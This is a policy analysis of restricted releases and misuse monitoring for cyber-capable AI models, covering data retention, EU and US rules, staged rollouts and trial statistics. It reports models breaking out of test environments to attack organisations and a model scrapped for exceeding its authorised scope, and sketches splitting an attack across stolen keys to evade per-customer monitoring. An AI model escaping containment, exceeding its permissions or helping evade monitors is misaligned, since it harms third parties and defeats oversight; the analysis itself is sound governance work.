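An attacker with API keys from four customer companies could send one step of a plan through each. Each company's storage would then contain a single harmless-looking request, and software that searches one company's records at a time could not connect the four requests.

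Anthropic justified its 30-day rule partly by the need to compare activity across accounts. Under the new system, it can still compare one customer's accounts with each other. Comparing different customers' text would require a program that held all their keys, the kind of access that banks objected to. OpenAI wants to detect people who "coordinate across accounts" but has not explained whether this includes accounts at different companies.

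The developers can still compare alerts. Five customers triggering the same kind of alert in one evening is a reason to look closer, but this helps only if each part of a plan split across accounts is suspicious enough to trigger an alert by itself. They can also compare account details without reading anyone's prompts. Anthropic linked the distillation campaigns partly through network addresses and shared payment methods. This should work fairly well against one group that opens hundreds of accounts, but badly against a thief whose stolen keys belong to unrelated companies with their own payment cards.

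Customer-held storage falls further short of the 30-day rule here than in the other three cases. Developers could make up some of the difference by having each customer's software send out coded fingerprints of suspicious material, such as the address of a server that receives stolen files. Matching fingerprints from two customers would reveal a connection without revealing the rest of the text. But each fingerprint discloses a little about the customer, and a bank's lawyers would want to know exactly how much.

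### Zero retention in the meantime

Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was ready. It first released that system on 23 November, about twelve weeks after announcing the interim arrangement. Anthropic also let some vetted members of its cyber programme who already had zero data retention keep it on Mythos 5.2.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's August risk report, quoted by Axios, which called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Within weeks, Anthropic had agreed to forgo retention for some customers. Either it thought these customers were safe enough without retention, or it accepted more risk to keep their business, or both.

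Classifiers still checked each request from these zero-retention accounts. Under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic discards the text but keeps the classifiers' results. It could therefore still detect when an account's requests were repeatedly blocked, but not a sequence of requests that each looked harmless.

During those weeks, vetting had to replace some of the monitoring, but it is only a partial substitute. Suppose a provider keeps no data from 1,000 organisations. Careful vetting cuts the number of malicious ones from ten to one, but thieves steal API keys from 20 of the others each year. Vetting has removed nine misusers and left 21, because a thief with a stolen key has the access approved for its owner.

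Account security offers more protection against theft. Keys in Anthropic's cyber programme expire after seven days, so a thief who cannot steal the next key has access for a week at most. This limit makes the exception for Mythos 5.2 easier to defend than vetting alone would, though a thief could still carry out a three-hour attack before the key expires.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the exceptions led to any harm. Anthropic may not fully know either, because it agreed not to keep the text that would reveal a missed attack.

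### The two systems in December 2026

On 4 December, Anthropic listed its system as one of three current arrangements for handling data on the Claude API, open to "eligible organizations". In September the company had aimed for broad availability in the autumn, but Metz described an early version in late November. Customers apply through a form, which Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says does not guarantee access. Firms that don't qualify can use the latest Opus model, for which Anthropic decided not to require retention, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

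OpenAI was testing its system with early customers in August and planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September. It is unclear whether OpenAI did either on time. Metz's November report covers OpenAI's zero-retention offer and its tests of private inference but does not mention Private Safety Processing.

It is also unclear how the system applies to GPT‑6 Cyber, which is trained to refuse less and which OpenAI gives only to separately approved members of Daybreak Red. The answer matters especially for these customers because of what the model will do for them. If they can use it with ordinary zero retention, safety depends mainly on vetting, secure log-ins and checks on individual requests. If they must use Private Safety Processing, OpenAI at least learns when a pattern looks dangerous.

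No independent test of either system appears to be public. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted in early September that neither company had published an outside audit of its design. Anthropic has published praise for its system from banks and software companies, including Wells Fargo, whose security chief said it gave the bank "exactly what we asked for". These customers helped design the system and wanted access to the models, and their comments concern who holds the data, not how many attacks the software catches. Gogia thinks the design is entirely feasible and that verifying it is the hard part, but this is also an opinion, not a test.

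An auditor would have to check the privacy and safety claims separately. For privacy, she could act as a dishonest employee at the developer and try to read a customer's stored text. For safety, she could stage the four cases with consenting customers, then record which attacks triggered an alert, how long each alert took and whether anyone responded.

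## Meeting legal duties and government requests

An outside audit of these monitoring systems would be voluntary, but a developer cannot decide everything about access freely. The law imposes some duties, the developer has made promises to regulators, and officials sometimes ask for more than either requires. The risks of refusing differ in each case.

| | Duty | Promise | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
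| Main example | The EU's AI Act | The EU's Code of Practice | Early access for the US government, and the limited preview of OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 |
| Who it applies to | Providers of the most advanced models on the EU market | Companies that signed | Companies that agree to take part |
| Risk of refusing | A fine, or restriction of the model in the EU | Having to show compliance with the Act some other way | No direct legal penalty, but possible pressure |

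### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU. The European Commission says only a small number of providers fall into this group. They must assess and reduce the risks and test their models, including by trying to make them fail. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties. Providers have longer to comply for models already on the market before August 2025.

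The Act requires a developer to reduce the risk but largely leaves the method open. It does not oblige the developer to vet users, cap their use or release a model in stages.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, describes methods that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories. Companies that don't sign may show compliance in their own way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

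### The Code's wording on access and monitoring

Measure 5.1 in the safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives "staging the access to the model" as an example of a safety measure. A developer can do this by "limiting API access to vetted users", by "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring", or by "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially".

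These are only examples, so a signatory can leave them out without breaking its promise to adopt "appropriate" safety measures that withstand attempts to defeat them. The chapter defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", and one of its recitals adds that signatories will often need measures that are at least state of the art. If every other leading developer vetted users of its exploit-writing tools, a signatory that gave such tools to everyone would probably have to show that its own method was just as effective.

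Signatories make a firmer promise on monitoring. They "will conduct appropriate post-market monitoring" to learn whether a model's risks have become unacceptable, and this must cover their own products that contain the model. The methods are optional, and the suggested ones include bug bounties, collecting information about breaches of use restrictions, and "privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis techniques". The measure sets no retention period, so Anthropic's 30-day rule and OpenAI's zero-retention offer could both satisfy it if each company can show it would notice serious misuse.

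Signatories also promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. A developer that sells paired versions therefore cannot show evaluators only the public one. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and they normally cannot delay the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

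Under Measure 4.2, a signatory judges for itself whether a model's risks are acceptable. If it finds them unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. It must then add safeguards and assess the risks again before going ahead.

### The Commission's power over the market

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to act on its own finding. *Article 93* (European Commission) lets it "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw the model or recall it. Although this is called a request, Article 101 of the Act allows fines for failing to comply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% would be €600 million.

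The conditions for using this power are loosely worded. The Commission can demand risk-reducing measures only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Restricting or recalling a model need only be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would presumably still expect good evidence for a recall.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. A developer that offered to reserve writing exploits for vetted users in Europe could not then drop the limit when a competitor did. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives providers procedural rights.

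So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test models itself (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)).

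Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, after their models broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. A spokesperson said the Commission had sent only information requests and was assessing the replies. It does not appear to have restricted any model under Article 93.

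### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The United States has no equivalent law, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

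Through the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The order counts the 30 days back from release to the trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. If the government took the full 30 days and the partners then had the model to themselves for two weeks, the public would get it 44 days after the government did.

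The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days and that the final text has no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

Developers may not be able to refuse comfortably. *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, says participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which showed other developers that the government had stronger tools than a voluntary framework.

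The White House said it finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement. The order makes the cyber test secret but not the framework, yet the administration has kept the framework's text private. A White House official argued in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the framework did not have to be public just because it was unclassified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

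The government has good reason to keep the test secret, because a detailed list of what the NSA looks for could help an attacker. It is less clear why the procedure must also be secret. A small developer outside the meetings can't plan for a review without knowing its threshold, terms and partners. Outsiders also can't tell how many models the government has reviewed or whether any review changed a release.

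The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says early review may reveal sooner where a model is weak or how it could be misused. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models or the review is too short.

### The GPT‑5.6 preview

The government first asked a company to limit a model before launch while this framework was still unwritten. OpenAI had been showing officials GPT‑5.6 for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, then asked the company to release it first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. On 24 June Altman spoke to Commerce Secretary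 Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT‑5.6 to about 20 companies, which it did not name. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. In its launch statement, OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". In the company's fuller account, reported in Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback.

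OpenAI complied but objected publicly. In the statement, quoted at length in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*, it said that government control over access should not be "the long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It complied because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

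The administration's reasons are known mostly from an unnamed source, who told Axios that GPT‑5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted adequate safeguards for any company's model of that calibre. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for alarming Washington by describing Mythos as a cyber weapon in April, but accepted that there was "some truth" in the concern (ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026)).

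OpenAI's results give the administration some support. OpenAI described Sol, the strongest of the three GPT‑5.6 models, as competitive with Mythos Preview in cybersecurity and said it was below "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber risk. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. The company admitted that combining the model with other tools could bring unforeseen risks, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

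The restriction also covered the two weaker models, Terra and Luna, but it is harder to justify for them. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT‑5.5, which was already on sale. Unless Terra was better at hacking than its general ability would suggest, holding it back denied attackers very little.

OpenAI made GPT‑5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began and close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for. The company had also planned to have human testers spend two more weeks trying to break the model's safeguards, so the request may have affected who could use the model in the meantime more than the release date. Neither side has published what the extra testing found.

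### Arguments over government selection

A government can know things about a customer that no developer can find out. An intelligence agency may have learned that an ordinary-looking consultancy works for a foreign service, but be unable to explain how it knows. The consultancy would pass a background check like those in Daybreak or Anthropic's programmes. That advantage probably mattered little for the 20 or so partners that OpenAI had picked itself. It would matter more with thousands of applicants, but the government would be too slow, since reviewing 10,000 of them at 20 a week would take almost ten years.

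The government could use this information without approving every customer, by telling developers which applicants to refuse, much as it publishes lists of sanctioned companies. Developers would handle the ordinary applications, leaving agencies to spend their time on the few applicants they know something about.

Supporters of a government role also want one rule for every firm, because a developer that acts alone in restricting a model may lose customers to a less careful rival. On the day of the order, OpenAI asked for binding national rules, including mandatory tests of the most powerful models before release, and argued that democratic governments should make such decisions rather than individual companies. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies like OpenAI. OpenAI's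 request is consistent with its complaint in June, because a government can test a model without choosing who buys it.

The GPT‑5.6 preview, however, was an arrangement with a single company, and most firms cannot read the framework that followed. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls the result an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". Roytburg and Nolan report that critics also worry that a company cannot appeal a decision against it.

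Favouritism is a risk even if every official acts honestly, because without written criteria nobody can show that a refusal was fair. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that the government could use partner selection against companies it was in conflict with. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, having sued after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. There is no public evidence that the administration used the GPT‑5.6 list to reward or punish anyone, but there could hardly be any because the names on the list are secret.

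In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the order as a voluntary and phased way to strengthen critical infrastructure. Thirteen days is also a short wait if it gives operators of power grids and hospitals time to fix flaws before attackers have the same model. Whether those operators got that time depends on who the 20 companies were.

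Foreign users have the weakest position, since they cannot vote out the officials who decide who gets access. A hospital in Lisbon may run the same software as one in Ohio and face the same attackers. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that when the framework was complete, it was unclear whether even allied governments could become trusted partners. A US agency has good reasons to put American infrastructure first, but the developer sells worldwide and should consider the harm to the customers it leaves out.

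On balance, government testing before release is much easier to defend than government selection of customers. Officials can bring expertise and secret information to a test, and a fixed deadline limits the delay. If they also choose customers, they should publish their criteria and let companies they refuse challenge the decision. The EU has written powers and procedural rights, but it had apparently not restricted a model four months after those powers took effect. US officials secured a restriction on GPT‑5.6 within weeks, without a published procedure.

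### Records that can defend a limit

A developer may have to explain a limit years later, to a regulator that was not involved. It should therefore write down the reasons when it sets the limit. The invented record below is for a model that writes exploits only for vetted users:

| Entry | Example | Related promise in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Deny exploit-writing to criminals who lack the skill, while defenders install patches | Justify why the model's risks are acceptable |
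| Evidence | Test results, a comparison with downloadable models, and the number of honest applicants turned away | Document evaluations and safety measures |
| Owner | The head of product, with a risk officer from outside the product team checking the work | Assign responsibility for managing and for monitoring risk |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or sooner if a downloadable model catches up | Update the report when its justification weakens |
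| Outside input | An official asked for the limit on 24 June and cited no legal power | Describe whether governments influenced the decision |

Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put the model on the market. They normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, so a review date less than six months away fits this cycle. They keep the supporting documentation for at least ten years after release. The evidence should include results that count against the limit, because a file with only favourable findings invites suspicion and the Commission can fine a provider for misleading answers.

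The entry on outside input matters most when the limit began as a request. OpenAI signed the Code, so its report on GPT‑5.6 should state whether the White House's input informed the decision to release the model in stages. This could be awkward if part of the explanation is a classified test result. Signatories may leave out what national security law forbids them to disclose, but the Code makes no exception for information a company merely agreed with officials to keep quiet. Before agreeing to a limit, a developer should ask the officials to put the request in writing, including any legal basis and what the developer may tell other regulators.

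## Easing a time-limited restriction or keeping it in force

A review date settles only when people will reconsider a limit. By choosing one of three designs, a developer can also decide in advance what would justify lifting the limit and what happens if nobody can agree. The designs are shown here for a hypothetical model that writes exploits only for vetted users.

| Design | Invented example | If nobody makes a decision | Typical failure |
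|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | The limit ends on 1 March | The limit ends | The date arrives before the danger has passed |
| Exit condition | The limit ends when software owners have repaired 90% of the critical flaws reported to them | The limit stays | Nobody measures the condition |
| Open-ended limit with reviews | A committee reconsiders the limit every three months | The limit stays | Every review renews it |

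A fixed end date lets customers plan and keeps the developer from quietly prolonging the limit. But the developer has to pick the date before it knows how long repairs will take. If it allows 90 days and owners have repaired only half the flaws by then, it must either release the model too early or break its promise.

An exit condition depends on the danger itself, so it avoids that problem if someone can measure whether the condition has been met. "When our safeguards are strong enough" is not measurable until the developer names a test and a passing score. Even the 90% condition in the table is hard to measure, because a developer can ask owners whether they have written a patch but usually can't see how many hospitals have installed it.

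Open-ended limits suit dangers that nobody understands yet. They tend to last because reviewers expect to be blamed if they ease a limit and an attack follows, but expect little blame if defenders never get access. Access can also stay restricted after a limit officially ends. The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Mythos 5 on 30 June 2026, yet in September Anthropic still offered the next version only to US organisations.

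A developer can call a restriction temporary without saying when it will end or what conditions must be met first. OpenAI described its restricted preview of GPT‑5.6 as a "short-term step" towards wider access "in the coming weeks". It widened access as promised, but customers had no date to plan around and no published test for when the restriction would end.

A better design sets a condition for lifting the limit, names a person who must check by a set date whether it has been met, and states what happens if that person doesn't. If the check is missed, the limit should stay in force where a mistake could start an epidemic, but lapse where attackers can already get nearly the same ability elsewhere.

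### The head-start argument

Most temporary limits on cyber-capable models are meant to give defenders the model first, so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have a tool that finds the same ones. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) made this case in April for giving Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and warned that such abilities would soon spread to people less committed to using them safely.

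The head start lasts until attackers can get a comparable model from someone else. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK's AISI put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. The gap starts when the leading model appears, so every week spent on contracts and vetting shortens the head start. If defenders need one month to find flaws and two to check them and write patches, a four-month gap leaves users one month to install the patches, and a seven-month gap leaves them four months.

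If AISI's range holds for Mythos Preview, open models would catch up with it between early August and early November 2026, though AISI cautions against such extrapolation. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. A developer should therefore test the best open model regularly instead of relying on these forecasts.

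A restriction prevents little harm once a downloadable model is as strong as the restricted one. A closed rival that catches up matters less, as long as its developer restricts it too. OpenAI described GPT‑5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview less than three months after Anthropic announced it, but attackers still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards. The release of an equally strong downloadable model is therefore a good condition for ending a restriction, and a developer can check for it by running that model through the tests that justified the limit.

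### Why a head start may not be enough

Repairs may take longer than the gap allows. By early June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. If owners repaired 1,000 a month (an invented rate), they would fix 4,000 in four months and 7,000 in seven. At twice that rate they would fix 8,000 in four months, so doubling the rate would achieve more than extending the restriction by three months.

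Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations in April, and in August it announced a further $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. The credits pay for the use of Claude, but a volunteer who maintains a project alone may lack time more than computing.

A published patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is then in more danger. Releasing thousands of patches in a few months could leave organisations that are slow to install them, such as hospitals with old equipment, worse off for a while.

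The restriction also slows the defenders it excludes. In the same June announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By then it had chosen about 200 organisations, at most 0.1% of that number.

How much this matters depends on what needs repairing. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video tool built into many other programs, and one repair can protect all of them. A small group of well-chosen partners can do a lot of good with software like this. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But partners can't fix code that a water company wrote for itself or settings that its staff got wrong. To fix those, the company or one of its suppliers needs access to the model. The argument for giving partners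 a head start is therefore strong for the first few months, while they work through shared software, and weaker after that.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that selective access lets AI companies influence which defenders can use the best tools, and that access to models has become a competitive advantage in the security business. A security firm left out of the first group may lose customers to one that was let in, even if its staff are better. Limiting how long the first group has exclusive access reduces this harm, which is a reason to set an end date even when the danger alone would justify an open-ended restriction.

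### GPT‑2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI began a staged release of GPT‑2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible English. It held back the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It published only a small version, with about 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), and promised to discuss the strategy publicly in six months.

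OpenAI then published larger versions, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Because each version was a downloadable file, OpenAI could limit how strong the available model was and pause before the next release, but it could not control who used a version or take it back once published.

OpenAI did publish its reasons. A report in August covered the first six months, and in November the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also released research on how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. The detection rate was about 95% for the full model. The evidence on misuse was weaker, because OpenAI had no way to monitor downloaded copies and conceded that it could not know about every threat.

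By then the restriction had lost much of its value. In August two researchers from Brown University had published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. GPT‑2 turned out to be less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, so the case provides little evidence of whether staging works against a serious threat. It is still a good example of a developer announcing a review and then holding it in public.

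### Project Glasswing from April to December 2026

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026 with 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally. It hoped to offer models of that strength widely once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to test those safeguards first on a less risky Opus model. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

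This condition for ending the restriction had no published threshold. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had met the condition or Anthropic had relaxed it.

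Anthropic published some evidence for the change, namely its bug bounty results. Three days after the release, the government suspended access because of the Amazon technique, which a search for universal jailbreaks had not ruled out.

The restricted version opened more gradually. Anthropic explained in August that it considers direct access the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can steer the model, while someone who receives only a patch or an alert can do much less. So it first offered Mythos 5's results through the Claude Security scanner and planned to add them to partners' products. From October, security teams and individual researchers could apply for direct access to Mythos 5.1.

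Anthropic eased its limits on work for outside customers in a similar order. In October it accepted applications only from firms whose own staff would run the model and give customers finished reports. By December it also accepted applications for defensive products whose users could not direct the model or see its raw output, provided data retention stayed on. It still did not accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

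Less evidence supports these later steps. For the June expansion, Anthropic cited the number of flaws its partners had found, which shows that access was useful but not that it was safe. It gave no count of security incidents among the first 50 organisations. Its review of misuse up to August is more relevant to safety and found no malicious activity on the Mythos models, but Anthropic had an interest in the result because it wanted to widen access.

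In April Anthropic also released a hash in place of details about unpatched flaws, which would have been dangerous to publish in full. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. When Anthropic later reveals the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had found the flaw by April. A developer could do the same with a sensitive red-team report on the day it eases a limit, and publish the report once it has fixed the weaknesses.

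### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026 and gave it first to security teams in its Fairwind programme. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* noted that Google had set no date for a public release. Google said paying API customers and subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive plan, would be next. It promised them access "as soon as possible" and said it would use feedback from the first group to refine the safeguards, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*.

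About two weeks later Google opened the model to developers and businesses worldwide. It also gave access to subscribers on the cheaper AI Pro plan, which was slightly more than it had promised, but free users still had to wait. Only the version with Google's full safeguards became widely available. The less restricted version stayed in Fairwind, which Google planned to open to hundreds of new partners, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

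RTTNews' *Google Begins Gemini 4 Argon Rollout With Access Limited To Paying Users* (2026) says Google delayed the wider release over concerns about misuse. Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon* gives the same reason and says Google used the time to test the safeguards further. But the figures Digital Trends relayed from the wider release are about productivity, such as a rise of more than 35% in code submitted by Google's own AI agents. They don't show what the extra tests found or what Google changed as a result.

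Google then restricted Argon's successor, Carbon, to selected defenders for about two weeks as well. The matching lengths suggest a planned schedule more than a decision that depended on test results, though they could be a coincidence. A schedule is fine if Google would have extended the restriction after a bad result, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have.

### GPT‑6 Cyber

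OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber to selected customers in Daybreak Red on 5 November 2026 and promised the rest of that tier access "over the coming weeks". On the same day it opened the older GPT‑5.6 Cyber to everyone in the tier, according to NDTV, so the tightest restriction now applied to the newer model instead.

OpenAI rated the new model "Critical" for cybersecurity, one level above GPT‑5.6 Cyber, which was a good reason for caution. It also had evidence that defenders would benefit. Its researchers used GPT‑6 Cyber to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. TechCrunch, as cited by The Vanguard USA (2026), put the cost of this search at $1.2 million. These results support the plan to ease the restriction, but they also support the restriction itself, because an attacker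 with similar access and money might find a comparable number of flaws.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, came with a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards. Evidence about the record of the older model, GPT‑5.6 Cyber, would have been more relevant to the decision to open that model. It had been in use for almost three months, long enough to learn how many approved accounts had been stolen and how often members had exceeded their permission. Neither NDTV nor The Vanguard USA reported either figure.

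It is unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise on GPT‑6 Cyber. At the end of November, its rules still required members of Daybreak Red to get separate approval. That could mean the expansion was incomplete, or that every member could now apply and most would succeed.

OpenAI had handled an earlier model in much the same way. According to CyberMaterial, about 30 partners had access to an updated GPT‑5.5‑Cyber in June, and OpenAI planned to widen access in the following months. The model's successor had arrived by August. Bloomberg (2026) reported that OpenAI also scrapped GPT‑6.1 Astra, a general model it had held back, in September because it did not stay within its authorised scope reliably enough, and released its replacement, GPT‑6.2 Astra, nearly two months later.

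Replacing a restricted model can solve the problem that led to the restriction, as long as the developer tests the replacement for that problem. But replacing the model also makes the developer's promises harder to check. If a developer says it will open a model when a condition is met and then releases a different model, nobody finds out whether the first model met the condition.

### How little a quiet trial proves

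Developers often give a small group of users access first and expand it if nothing goes wrong. An early release without problems is reassuring, but it rules out much less risk than people tend to assume.

Suppose each of 50 organisations independently has a 6% chance of a serious incident during the trial, such as a theft of its access. The chance that all 50 avoid one is 0.94 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 4.5%. A trial with no incidents therefore rules out rates above roughly 6% with 95% confidence, and nothing lower. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three:

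**Highest rate still plausible = 3 ÷ number of organisations**

If none of 200 organisations has an incident, the 95% upper confidence bound on the incident rate is 1.5%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need 3,000 organisations without an incident.

These figures assume that the developer notices every incident. If it notices only half of them, the plausible rate doubles, because a quiet trial may simply be one in which nobody caught anything:

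| Organisations with no known incident | All incidents detected | Half detected | One in five detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 12% | 30% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 3% | 7.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Project Glasswing shows why the last columns matter. The Discord group that used Mythos Preview for two weeks gained access through one of Anthropic's contractors, so a count of incidents at the partner organisations would have stayed at zero throughout.

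The length of the trial matters too. Fifty organisations that use a model for two weeks have about 1.9 years of use between them. With no incidents, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 1.9, or about 1.6 incidents per organisation per year. Two weeks without a serious incident therefore can't rule out an average of more than one per organisation per year. Two weeks is long enough to find an obvious fault in the safeguards, which may be all the developer wants.

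The rule also helps in deciding how fast to expand:

**Incidents still plausible in the next group = 3 × size of the next group ÷ size of the trial**

After a trial with 50 organisations and no detected incidents, adding 150 more could bring up to nine incidents, even if detection was perfect. Expanding from 200 organisations to 20,000 after a similar result could bring up to 300. The worst case depends on how many times larger the group becomes, so a developer that can tolerate about ten incidents should roughly triple or quadruple the group at each step.

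Even this is optimistic, because new members usually differ from the old ones. Anthropic picked its first partners from the largest technology companies, which have excellent security teams, so a clean record at Apple and Microsoft is weak evidence that a testing firm with five employees will have one too. Incidents may not be independent either, since one contractor can work for several organisations and one stolen password can open several accounts.

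A red team can learn more than a quiet trial from far fewer people, because every tester is trying to cause a failure, while a trial with honest partners may include no attackers. If 50 hired testers apply for access with false papers and none gets in, the developer can rule out a success rate above about 6% for applicants of that skill.

### A procedure for reviewing a limit

The person who decides whether to ease a limit should not be someone whose sales depend on the decision. In the hypothetical case of the exploit-writing model, the head of product could propose easing the limit, and the risk officer from outside the product team would decide. If they disagree, the limit stays until the next review. After two reviews that end in disagreement, the question should go to the board with both arguments in writing, so that the risk officer can't extend a temporary limit indefinitely.

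Someone outside the product team collects the evidence before the meeting. Any one of four findings could justify easing the limit:

- Attackers can already get the ability elsewhere. For example, a downloadable model completes at least 90% as many of the exploit tests.
- New safeguards now stop the misuse that the limit was meant to stop. A red team with full knowledge of them fails to get a working exploit in an agreed number of hours.
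- Defenders have finished most of the repairs, and users have installed them.
- The limit shuts out many more honest users than the developer expected, and the harm it prevents is too small to make up for that.

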